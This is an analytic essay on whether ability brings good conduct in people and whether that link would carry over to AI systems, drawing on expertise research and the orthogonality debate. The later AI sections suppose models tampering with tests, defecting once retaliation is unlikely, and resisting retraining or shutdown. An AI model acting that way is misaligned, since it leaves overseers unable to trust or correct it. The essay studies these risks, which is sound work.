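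Many of the scientists who opposed the Nazis had no real choice. Einstein, Max Born and Lise Meitner could not have had careers under the regime, whatever they thought of its other policies. The economic historian Fabian Waldinger estimates that German universities dismissed between 13 and 18 per cent of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians in 1933 and 1934, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. Their presence on the Allied side is mainly evidence about whom the Nazis persecuted. A fairer test would be whether, among scientists the party would have accepted, the best were less likely to join than the rest. This might be true of physicists, but they are a special case because so many of them had Jewish teachers, friends and co-authors.

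In *Doctors Under Hitler* (1989), the historian Michael Kater estimates that about 45 per cent of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a far higher rate than in the general population and about twice the rate among teachers. Some joined without believing in Nazism, because membership helped a doctor's career and the expulsion of Jewish doctors created vacancies. But opportunism on that scale hardly suggests that training and ability came with good will. Doctors also chose the victims when the regime murdered tens of thousands of disabled people in gas chambers. Students were early supporters of the Nazis too, and Nazis took control of the national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler became chancellor.

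The officials who organised the Holocaust were mostly well educated. Fifteen men met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and eight of them had doctorates. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leading officials of the Reich Security Main Office, which controlled the Gestapo and directed the mobile killing squads. About two thirds had university degrees and about a third had doctorates, at a time when only a few per cent of Germans went to university.

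Test scores provide similar evidence. Before the main Nuremberg trial, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 of the defendants. Their average score was 128, which would put them in about the top 3 per cent of the population. Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of the central bank, scored highest at 143, and Julius Streicher, who published a crude antisemitic newspaper, scored lowest at 106. The exact numbers are doubtful because Gilbert used a translation of an American test and the scoring's age allowance favoured the older men. The court also acquitted three of the 21, including Schacht.

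The officials' high scores show that the regime had no trouble finding able people to run it. But high scores are not surprising among people who ran a government, so they can't show that intelligent Germans were more likely than others to become Nazis. Aaronson could reply that none of these officials was a first-rate mind like Planck. That may be true, but his claim would then cover only a few dozen people. Germany had many thousands of very able doctors, lawyers and administrators, and their ability seems to have done little to keep them from serving the regime.

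## How growing skill changes the role of rules of thumb

Able people might behave differently from others, even with the same motives, because they treat rules differently. Beginners in almost any field follow rules of thumb, and experts often ignore them. A person who gets better at judging moral situations might likewise stop needing rules such as "do not lie". This could be good or bad for everyone else, depending on how accurate the person's judgement has become and what the person wants.

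### What heuristics do for a limited reasoner

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces full calculation. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each player means considering more than two trillion sequences. A beginner who learns that a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three can decide in seconds whether to swap one for the other, and will usually be right even though the rule ignores nearly everything on the board.

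Heuristics also go wrong in predictable ways. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give the example of Julie, a student who read fluently at age four. When people guess her final grades, most choose grades as impressive as her early reading. They answer an easier question, how precocious she was, instead of the harder one about her grades. If early reading and final grades correlate at 0.2, and Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average, the best guess puts her grades only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

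Even a crude rule is more consistent than a thoughtful person, because it always gives the same answer to the same case. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that predicted that clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so the improvement must have come from consistency.

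### From following rules to seeing what to do

*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), by the mathematician Stuart Dreyfus and his brother, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, describes how people outgrow rules. The table uses the driving examples from Stuart Dreyfus's later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004).

| Stage | How the person decides | Example |
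| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | Applies strict rules to features that anyone can recognise | Changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Adds maxims that take some experience to apply | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan and attends only to what matters for it | Considers speed and road surface on a bend, concludes that the car is going too fast, then works out what to do |
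| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, but still has to decide what to do | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Lifts a foot off the accelerator without thinking about it |

The hardest step comes after competence. A novice whose car stalls on a hill can blame the rule, but a competent driver has to choose a plan without a manual, so she feels responsible for the choice, elated when it works and remorseful when it doesn't. Dreyfus thinks these feelings teach people to tell situations apart. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that those who stayed detached stopped improving and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules.

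The Dreyfus brothers also ran an experiment to show how little an expert needs to calculate. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, had to add up numbers arriving at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. His opponent was slightly weaker but still a master, and Kaplan more than held his own. The experiment tested only one player, and good players do think when they have the time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters make more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, which suggests that they don't rely on intuition alone.

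Gary Klein's account of expertise gives thought a larger role. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders make decisions, and found that a commander usually considered only one option, where they had expected him to compare two. The commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If he saw a problem he adjusted the plan, and he turned to another only if he couldn't make the first one work. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

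Experts often can't say what they have recognised. Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of signs, a few of which were the opposite of those in adults. They turned these signs into a training programme that taught new nurses, as rules, what the experts had recognised by intuition.

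Rules still help experts by protecting them against lapses of attention. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical checklist, even though the surgeons already knew everything on it. But hospitals in Ontario later saw no significant improvement from adopting checklists, so the benefit may depend on how seriously staff take them.

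### When intuition deserves trust

Klein made his career by studying impressive experts, and Daniel Kahneman made his by studying mistakes. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and he felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. When he and Klein set out to write about their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. In their view, an intuition deserves trust if it meets two conditions:

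- The environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues.
- The person has had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Feeling confident is not on the list, because people can't tell whether an intuition came from skill or from a misleading heuristic.

A burning building gives signs before it collapses, so an experienced commander's hunch about it is worth hearing. A trader's hunch about a share price is worth much less, because other traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict the price. An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain, as in poker. Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012), in *When should I trust my gut?*, tested people's intuitions about how difficult basketball shots were and whether designer handbags were fake. People who knew the subject well gained more from using intuition instead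 of careful analysis than people who did not.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease.

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argues that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Experience produces real skill in chess masters, test pilots, accountants, livestock judges and insurance analysts, among others. It does much less for stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and people who select staff. Nurses, doctors and auditors appear on both lists. Auditors, for example, can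 be expert at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Most of the occupations on the second list require people to judge other people. According to a summary of Shanteau's article on the forum LessWrong, experts do better with decisions about things than about behaviour. They also do better when the task is repetitive, feedback is available and experts agree about what they are looking at. Fields can improve over time. Early blacksmiths worked largely by guesswork, but modern metallurgists have tests for almost everything that matters.

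### Whether ethics is a field for experts

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, suggest that people learn ethics in the same stages as they learn to drive. They imagine a child who has learned never to lie. When a murderer asks where a friend is hiding, the child tells the truth and the friend dies. The child then adopts a new maxim, such as never lying unless the truth might get someone seriously hurt. That maxim also fails in some cases, and with enough experience the child becomes an adult who knows when to lie without consulting any rule.

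For the analogy with chess and driving to work, ethics needs an equivalent of winning a game or skidding off the road. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recognise this and propose that an expert ethical response is one that accepted ethical experts would give and approve of. A learner also has to feel satisfaction or regret when society considers it appropriate. They admit that this is circular but don't think the circularity is vicious.

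This circularity seems harmless when a community's most respected members really are good. But a young man who grew up among slave owners, and learned to feel regret whenever they thought he should, would become an expert in their morality. In chess, by contrast, whether a move is checkmate doesn't depend on the spectators' approval.

People can acquire real skill in some parts of ethics but very little in others. The table applies Shanteau's contrasts to two moral tasks.

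| | Comforting an upset friend | Lying for a good cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice | Most people do it many times | Serious cases are rare and differ from one another |
| Feedback | The friend's face often shows within seconds whether it is working | The person deceived may not find out for years, or ever |
| Agreement | Kind people mostly agree about what helps | Thoughtful people often disagree |
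| Objective check | Whether the friend feels better | None that everyone accepts |

The feedback people get from lying also tends to mislead them. A man who tells white lies to protect his wife's feelings will notice when they succeed, but if she begins to discount everything nice he says, he may never connect this with the lies.

Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals who are skilled at one task often become overconfident about a related one. The same could easily happen in ethics. Someone with excellent judgement about friends and colleagues may feel just as sure about whether to deceive the public in a crisis, although nothing in her experience has tested her judgement on such questions.

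Schwitzgebel, who studied the conduct of ethics professors, also tested how stable philosophers' moral judgements are. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by turning it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can save them only by pushing a man into its path. People who first read about pushing the man tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly.

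The order of the dilemmas affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also changed which principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and consider other versions of each case. This did not reduce the order effect, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues.

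A chess master whose judgment of a position depended on which position he had looked at before it would lose games and have to improve. Philosophers get no such correction on trolley problems, so their experience fails the second of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The experiments are weaker evidence about everyday moral skills such as tact, which people don't learn by thinking about trolley problems. But lying for a good cause is much more like a trolley problem than like comforting a friend, because it is rare, high-stakes and hard to check.

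### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

R. M. Hare built a moral theory around the limits of human judgement. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagines an archangel who knows all the consequences of every act, thinks instantly and has no bias in his own favour. The archangel needs no rules, because he can work out the best act in each case. His opposite, whom Hare calls a prole, has human weaknesses to an extreme degree and has to rely on rules and habits.

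Hare thinks each of us is partly like both, so we need to think about morality at two levels. At the critical level, usually in a calm moment, we choose the principles that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. These principles have to be simple enough to teach and to remember under pressure. At the intuitive level, we follow them and feel guilty when we don't. We return to critical thinking mainly when two principles conflict, for example when keeping a promise to meet someone would mean leaving an injured stranger by the road.

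The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that keeping a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good is mere "rule worship". A reply based on Hare's theory is that people in the middle of a difficult situation rarely know that breaking the rule would do more good, even when they think they do.

Bernard Williams had a deeper worry, that one person can't combine the two levels. Someone who truly values honesty doesn't see it as a useful device, and if she comes to see it that way when she reflects calmly, she may stop feeling bound by it. This is a real risk, but people do sometimes manage to combine the two. A recovering alcoholic may know that one glass of wine at a wedding would probably do no harm, and that "never have the first drink" is a device. He still treats the rule as absolute because he remembers what happened when he judged each drink on its merits.

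### Rules against our own cleverness

The alcoholic's judgement fails in a particular direction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, thinks everyone's does. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argues that evolution gave people minds that sincerely see selfish acts as public-spirited. A revolutionary may honestly believe that the tribe would be better off with him in charge. But his ancestors left more descendants by believing such things and seizing power, whether or not the beliefs were true, so his belief is poor evidence that he should take over.

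Yudkowsky's remedy is to forbid the act that the bias recommends. A person should not cheat to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when it would be for the good of the tribe. He deliberately leaves out the word "seems", because ambitious people will always answer that in their case the benefit is real. The rule depends entirely on the direction of the bias. He says that creatures who exaggerated the harm their own gains did to others would need the opposite rule, or they might refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. He would not extend the ban to artificial minds that make accurate estimates and have no such bias.

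The evolutionary story is speculative, but experiments support the claim that the bias exists. In the 1990s George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the evidence from a real lawsuit about a traffic accident and assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant. The students then predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 higher on average than defendants. In a later version, some pairs learned their roles only after reading the evidence, and far fewer of those pairs failed to settle. The bias seems to work partly by changing how people read the facts, so someone who has it would not notice anything wrong.

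In a companion essay, *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky gives a different reason for firm rules. Some acts usually turn out well but occasionally go disastrously wrong, for reasons the person did not foresee. For example, many different facts might expose a lie, and the liar can't list them all in advance.

Yudkowsky doubts that a clever person who knows about these dangers can correct for them by recalculating, because the recalculation uses the same biased mind. He adds that when people decide they have become smarter than their ethics, they nearly always argue for looser rules. If they were only correcting errors, they would sometimes argue for stricter ones.

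Yudkowsky still does not claim that such rules have no exceptions. In 1944 the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The watchman found him and his companions, believed their story that they were fleeing the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky says he can't condemn this, though he notes that Germany would probably not have built a bomb anyway. Eighty years later, people still disagree about whether Haukelid was right, so it is hard to see how anyone could learn from experience to make such decisions well.

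### When breaking the rule is worth it

Simple arithmetic shows how good a person's judgement has to be. Suppose Anna faces 100 situations in which she could lie, and lying would be better in 5 of them. She recognises 90 per cent of these exceptions, but she also mistakes 10 per cent of the other 95 cases for exceptions.

If Anna lies whenever it seems right to her, she should expect to tell 4.5 justified lies and 9.5 mistaken ones. She judges 90 per cent of both kinds of case correctly, but real exceptions are so rare that when she is convinced she has found one, she is right only about a third of the time (4.5 out of 14). If a mistaken lie does as much harm as a justified one does good, she would do better never to lie.

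Her judgement beats the rule if she can reduce her false alarms. The two policies do equally well when she lies wrongly 4.5 times in 95, which is about 4.7 per cent. In general, let p be the share of cases that are real exceptions, h the share of those that she spots, and f the share of ordinary cases that she mistakes for exceptions. If a justified lie does G units of good and a mistaken one does L units of harm, judging case by case is better when

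p × h × G > (1 − p) × f × L

| False alarms | Justified lies per 100 cases | Mistaken lies per 100 cases | Better policy with equal stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 | Never lie |
| 4.7% | 4.5 | 4.5 | No difference |
| 2% | 4.5 | 1.9 | Judge each case |

The stakes matter as much as Anna's accuracy. If a mistaken lie does three times as much harm as a justified lie does good, she has to get her false alarm rate below about 1.6 per cent.

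She could also follow the rule except in obvious cases. If she then caught only half of the real exceptions, but her false alarms dropped to 1 per cent, she would lie correctly 2.5 times and wrongly about once, which is better than never lying. The child's second maxim, which allowed lies to prevent serious harm, works this way. It requires less skill than full case-by-case judgement and probably suits most people better.

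Practice can reduce ordinary errors but may leave bias untouched. Imagine that Anna's false alarm rate is 2 per cent when she has nothing to gain and 20 per cent when a lie would benefit her. If she measures her accuracy on cases where she has no stake, she will conclude that she can trust herself. In 100 tempting cases, she would tell 19 mistaken lies and only 4.5 justified ones. A rule against lying for her own benefit would prevent most of the damage and do little harm in the cases where she judges well.

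Even a benevolent expert with perfect judgement in each case has a reason to keep some rules she no longer needs for her own guidance, because other people rely on them too. Imagine a doctor who examines 100 scans, 10 of which show serious disease. Out of kindness, he tells 4 of those 10 patients that their scans are clear. If his patients learn that he does this, the 90 who are healthy can no longer be sure of the good news. A benevolent expert has to weigh that harm too.

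### The same skill with selfish aims

So far Anna has wanted the best outcome for everyone. The formula also works for someone who wants only money, if G is what he gains from a successful lie and L is what he loses from a failed one.

Suppose that a salesman could profit by lying in 20 of every 100 conversations, and that in the other 80 the customer would catch him. As a beginner, he spots 90 per cent of the good opportunities but also misjudges 40 per cent of the bad ones. If he lied whenever it looked safe, he would get away with 18 lies and get caught in 32, so he does better by always being honest, assuming a failed lie loses as much as a successful one gains. After years of practice, he misjudges only 5 per cent of the bad opportunities. The same approach would now give him 18 successful lies and only 4 failures, which makes it more profitable than honesty. His motives haven't changed,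 but he now tells 22 lies in every 100 conversations instead of none.

As beginners, Anna and the salesman both did best by following the same rule of honesty, and an observer could not have told them apart. With more skill, Anna could break the rule to help people in the rare cases where honesty would hurt them, while the salesman could break it to cheat. A rule of thumb therefore protects others from a selfish person only until he is skilled enough to do without it. An unskilled person's honesty is weak evidence of how they would behave with more skill.

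Some psychologists think this happens in ordinary people within seconds. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak propose that people develop a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life. When they stop to think, they notice situations in which it doesn't.

Their main test was a game for four strangers who play once and never meet. Each starts with, say, 40 cents and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. If all four give everything, each ends up with 80 cents. But a player gets back only half a cent for every cent he gives, so someone who keeps his money while the others give all of theirs ends up with a dollar.

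People who decided faster gave more. That alone does not show that their first impulse was to cooperate, because people also decide quickly when a choice seems easy. In 2015 Ian Krajbich and colleagues made selfish choices the faster ones by changing the payoffs. Rand and his colleagues also controlled the timing, telling some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least that long, and the hurried players gave more. The effect of intuition seemed to depend on experience, and was clearer among players who said the people they dealt with in daily life were mostly cooperative. In 2014 Rand and colleagues pooled 15 of their own studies and found that hurrying made less difference to people who had taken part in such experiments before. Both results make sense if cooperation is a habit that people bring from outside the laboratory and unlearn when it no longer benefits them.

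A larger test did not reproduce the effect of time pressure. In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 replications from different laboratories, following a plan they had published in advance. Hurried players gave 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is effectively no difference. In the original study, hurried players had given 8.6 points more.

The replication also showed how the original result could have arisen. About two thirds of the hurried players failed to answer in time, while very few of those told to wait answered too early. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded everyone who missed the time limit, as the original analysis had done, a gap of 10.4 points appeared. They were then comparing the quickest third of one group with nearly all of the other. If quick deciders are more generous anyway, that comparison produces a gap even if hurrying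 them changed nothing. The same kind of selection effect makes a hospital's most skilled staff look unkind.

Meta-analyses have reached different conclusions. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 67 studies and found about 17 per cent more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, but only in games where selfishness could not hurt the player later. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues examined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a much smaller effect. Without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Telling people to follow their emotions may suggest that they ought to be generous, so those six experiments do not reliably isolate the effect of intuition.

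The evidence that thinking makes people more selfish is therefore weak, although Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, report that language models cooperate less in such games when they reason first. There is better evidence that people drop a cooperative rule once they see that it doesn't benefit them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell more among high scorers than among low scorers once it became less profitable.

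## Whether the human link should be expected in artificial agents

Although a selfish person may become less honest as his skill grows, people tend to expect a cleverer machine to be a better one.

### What people expect of a clever machine

Myers and Everett tested this expectation in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In an early study, participants read experts' predictions about how intelligent AI would become. Those who read the optimistic version expected future AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Another study used success in vaccine research as the example of an AI's intelligence. This mixed up being intelligent with doing good, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

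In one of the later studies, 362 people were told about either Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Each began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough (the pill, in Tom's case). Participants rated the agent before and after the change on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Change for OmegaAI | Change for Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral knowledge | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Moral motivation | +1.8 | +0.8 |
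| Trustworthiness | +2.0 | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Danger | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Participants initially rated OmegaAI 1.8 points less trustworthy than Tom, but by the end they rated the two equally. The story again defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, so it gave them no reason to think OmegaAI's goals had improved.

The results on danger varied across studies. In this study, OmegaAI seemed slightly less dangerous after the change, though the evidence was weak. In three others, its intelligence made no clear difference to how dangerous it seemed. The last study asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change the agent, and they expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that two effects oppose each other, because a more intelligent machine could do more harm but people also think it would be less inclined to.

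It is odd that the machine gained more credit than the human, since people live by cooperating, and that gives at least some reason to expect clever people to see the point of decency. Myers and Everett suggest that we think of human morality as intuitive but think a machine would have to work it out. In the last study, however, participants expected about the same gain in moral motivation for both, so the difference may depend on how researchers ask the question.

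The participants were British volunteers who rated imaginary agents and had nothing at stake, and some may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make it safe. Myers and Everett worry that if people credit intelligence for good behaviour that comes from safety work, they will see less need to fund that work.

### The argument from people to machines

Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

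1. Among people, the more able tend to behave better.
2. They behave better because of their ability.
3. AI systems will have that ability, and eventually more of it than people have.
4. So AI systems will tend to behave well, and will behave better as they become more able.

The first premise is true in a modest form. More intelligent people commit fewer violent crimes and may lie less for small gains, though they don't seem to care more about others. The third premise is also reasonable if "ability" means the ability to achieve aims. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second. If tall people ran faster because they have longer legs, we might expect a tall robot to run faster too. But if the reason were that well-fed children grow tall and also get better coaching, we couldn't infer anything about the robot's speed from its height.

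The orthogonality thesis, which critics often cite against the argument, refutes the stronger claim that a highly intelligent machine would have to be good, but it does not refute the argument itself.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An AI could therefore be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

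The words "more or less" are there because some combinations fail. A very simple system can't hold a very complex goal, and a highly intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Because of cases like these, Stuart Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He defends the restricted claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For machines that people could actually build, he makes the still weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

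Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must accept some very strong claims, including that there is some goal no capable machine could have. Humanity would then be bound to fail at designing a capable machine with that goal, even with a million years and enormous resources, and even if a powerful and truthful being offered us a great reward for success, threatened to destroy us if we failed, and promised never to switch the machine on.

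*Orthogonality*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another argument. A parent who could feed a family only by selling tiny titanium cubes would find clever ways to make them, and would not stop just because cubes are boring. A machine could do the same calculations and act on them directly, with no family to feed. It might get full marks in an ethics exam, but its answers would have no effect on what it did.

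These arguments seem right about what is possible, but they don't establish what is common. A car factory may be able to fit any engine to a car of any colour and still sell most of its fastest cars in red. Similarly, every combination of intelligence and goals might be possible even if most of the intelligent machines that people build are kind, or most are cruel. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that a chosen goal would be easy to build in. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that it leaves open which goals a given training method will tend to produce.

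Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers not to count on intelligence to supply good goals. A particular team will build the first highly capable AI systems, and it will aim at a narrow range of goals.

### Which causes an AI would share

The human link will carry over only if its causes do. At least five causes could connect ability with good conduct in people.

**Upbringing and health.** Some conditions affect both traits. Lead poisoning makes children score lower on tests and probably makes them more impulsive, while a stable home may help with both learning and self-control. Family background probably explains part of the link between intelligence and violence in the Swedish data. An AI has no childhood, but its developer could play a similar role, since a company with skilled staff and plenty of money might produce models that are both more capable and better behaved.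 That would be a new and less reliable cause, because a company can cut its spending on the model's conduct without making the model less capable.

Competent people have more legal ways to succeed. Someone who can earn a good salary, for example, has less reason to rob a shop. The same could be true of artificial agents. A capable programming system can write code that passes its tests, while a weaker one may be able to pass only by tampering with them. The effect lasts as long as the honest method works and is easier than cheating, so a harder task could bring back the incentive to cheat. It also requires someone to check for cheating, as the police and courts do for people.

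**Repeated dealings with equals.** In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was worth 192 points and defecting only 125, because the partner would retaliate. Against a partner who never did, a defector could expect 200 (50 in each of four rounds). If the chance of retaliation is q, a player who always defects can expect

200 − 75q

This is more than 192 when q is below 8/75, or about 11 per cent. An AI that people can retrain or switch off has a reason to cooperate if it has goals that retraining or shutdown would frustrate. An AI far more capable than its partners might be able to reduce the chance of retaliation below that threshold. Armstrong makes the same point in a footnote, saying that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

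**Social instincts.** Bostrom points out that human minds are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Even an alien, if it came from a social species, might be loyal to its group and resent freeloaders, but an artificial mind need not care about either loyalty or freeloading. Since nearly everyone has social instincts, they can't by themselves explain why able people behave better than others. They matter because they lead people to use their abilities to help others. A clever person who feels sorry for a neighbour is more likely to find a way to help, but cleverness without sympathy would not lead to help. Bostrom was writing before developers trained large models on human text, and this training may give models something that works like these instincts.

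**Moral learning.** *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Leonard Dung, 2024) discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning about the world and learning about morality depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, it would be hard to remove an AI's sensitivity to moral considerations without damaging its general intelligence. Moral learning is the cause most likely to carry over to artificial agents, because an agent has to understand what people consider fair in order to predict them, though it may not care about fairness as a result.

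Ability also works against benevolence by giving people more ways to profit from dishonesty. The overall correlation in people is the net result of the good and bad effects, which partly cancel out.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much of the link might carry over to artificial agents. In a simple linear model, with every trait measured in standard deviations, the correlation between ability and good conduct is the sum of the contributions from each causal route. Each contribution is the product of the effects along that route. If a one-unit improvement in upbringing raises ability by 0.4 and good conduct by 0.2, that route contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The table assumes a total correlation of 0.20 in people.

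| Route from ability to good conduct | People | AI that people can correct | AI that nobody can correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upbringing and health | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal ways to succeed | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Repeated dealings with equals | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Social instincts that ability can serve | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral learning | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| More ways to profit from dishonesty | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
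| Total | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

A person above the median in ability has a 56 per cent chance of also being above the median in conduct. The chance is 53 per cent for the correctable AI systems and 49 per cent for the others. If moral learning in machines produces understanding without concern, the totals for both groups of AI systems fall by another 0.03.

The numbers could easily be wrong, but the example shows that two populations can have much the same abilities and quite different correlations. It also shows that the largest losses come from causes outside the agent, such as parents, employers and partners who can retaliate. People who say that intelligence makes us better may be attributing to intelligence the effects of the society around us.

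A correlation near zero would mean only that more capable AI systems behave no better than the rest, and all of them might still behave well. Developers also train models directly for good conduct, which could outweigh everything the table includes but is not listed there.

### Beyond the human range

Even if every cause carried over, the link might not hold at levels of ability far above the human range, which machines may reach but studies of people do not cover. Similarly, children grow about six centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten, but extending that trend to the age of 40 would predict adults more than three metres tall.

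Suppose the best straight-line prediction of conduct from ability C is 0.2C, with both in standard deviations from the human average. A slightly curved relationship, such as 0.2C − 0.01C², would look almost the same in people. For anyone within two standard deviations of the average, the two predictions differ by at most 0.04, and a study would need about 20,000 participants to have an even chance of detecting the curve. The difference grows with the square of C. For an agent 20 standard deviations above the human average in ability, the straight line predicts conduct 4 standard deviations above average, while the curve predicts average conduct.

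| Ability | Conduct predicted by the straight line | Conduct predicted by the curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 6 | −3 |

Nobody knows whether a curve like this is correct, or even whether it makes sense to say that a machine is 20 human standard deviations above average. But there is a reason to expect some kind of bend, because it is a good strategy to cooperate with equals only while there are equals, and to follow the law only while someone can enforce it. Both reasons for good conduct could grow stronger as competence rises through the human range and then disappear above it.

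This problem is less serious for AI systems of roughly human ability, although their abilities are uneven. A model may know more law than any lawyer and still make a mistake no lawyer would make, so no single human level describes its ability.

### Whether knowledge improves goals

Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could care only about paperclips, but he thinks such a machine would take some effort to produce. He compares it to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science and now cares mostly about heroin. Such people exist, but something has usually happened to separate their intelligence from their goals.

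Aaronson calls his alternative the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If you draw two traits as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them, so traits at right angles are uncorrelated. Aaronson doesn't give a figure, but a correlation of 0.2 would fit his description, since it corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees.

His main argument is about education. He thinks it has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis as a practical guide, he argues, can't believe that knowledge makes people better. He also finds it strange that a machine could master moral philosophy, if only to deceive us, without ever using it to question its own goal. (He takes the record of scientists under Nazism as further support, though that record is much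 less clear than he suggests.)

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, also on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*. They agree that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but regard this as a fact about people. People have preferences about their own preferences, and many would like to be more compassionate. Knowledge helps them become so. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have strange preferences about its own preferences too, so if it changed as it grew wiser, it would change in a strange direction.

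This shows that Aaronson's dilemma is false. Someone can believe that education improves people by building on sympathy they already have, and still doubt that it would improve a mind without any. The abolition of slavery fits that view well. Many abolitionists tried to make people see enslaved men and women as fellow human beings, which would have been pointless if their readers had felt nothing for other human beings.

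However, the reply works only if the AI's preferences are strange to begin with. The orthogonality thesis does not establish that, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about how training shapes goals. Aaronson doubts that powerful AI systems will pursue a single goal. He notes that we could describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful and inoffensive, as predicting the next piece of text, or as both. He thinks an AI having several partial or changeable goals, including the pursuit of wisdom, would rule out the paperclip disaster.

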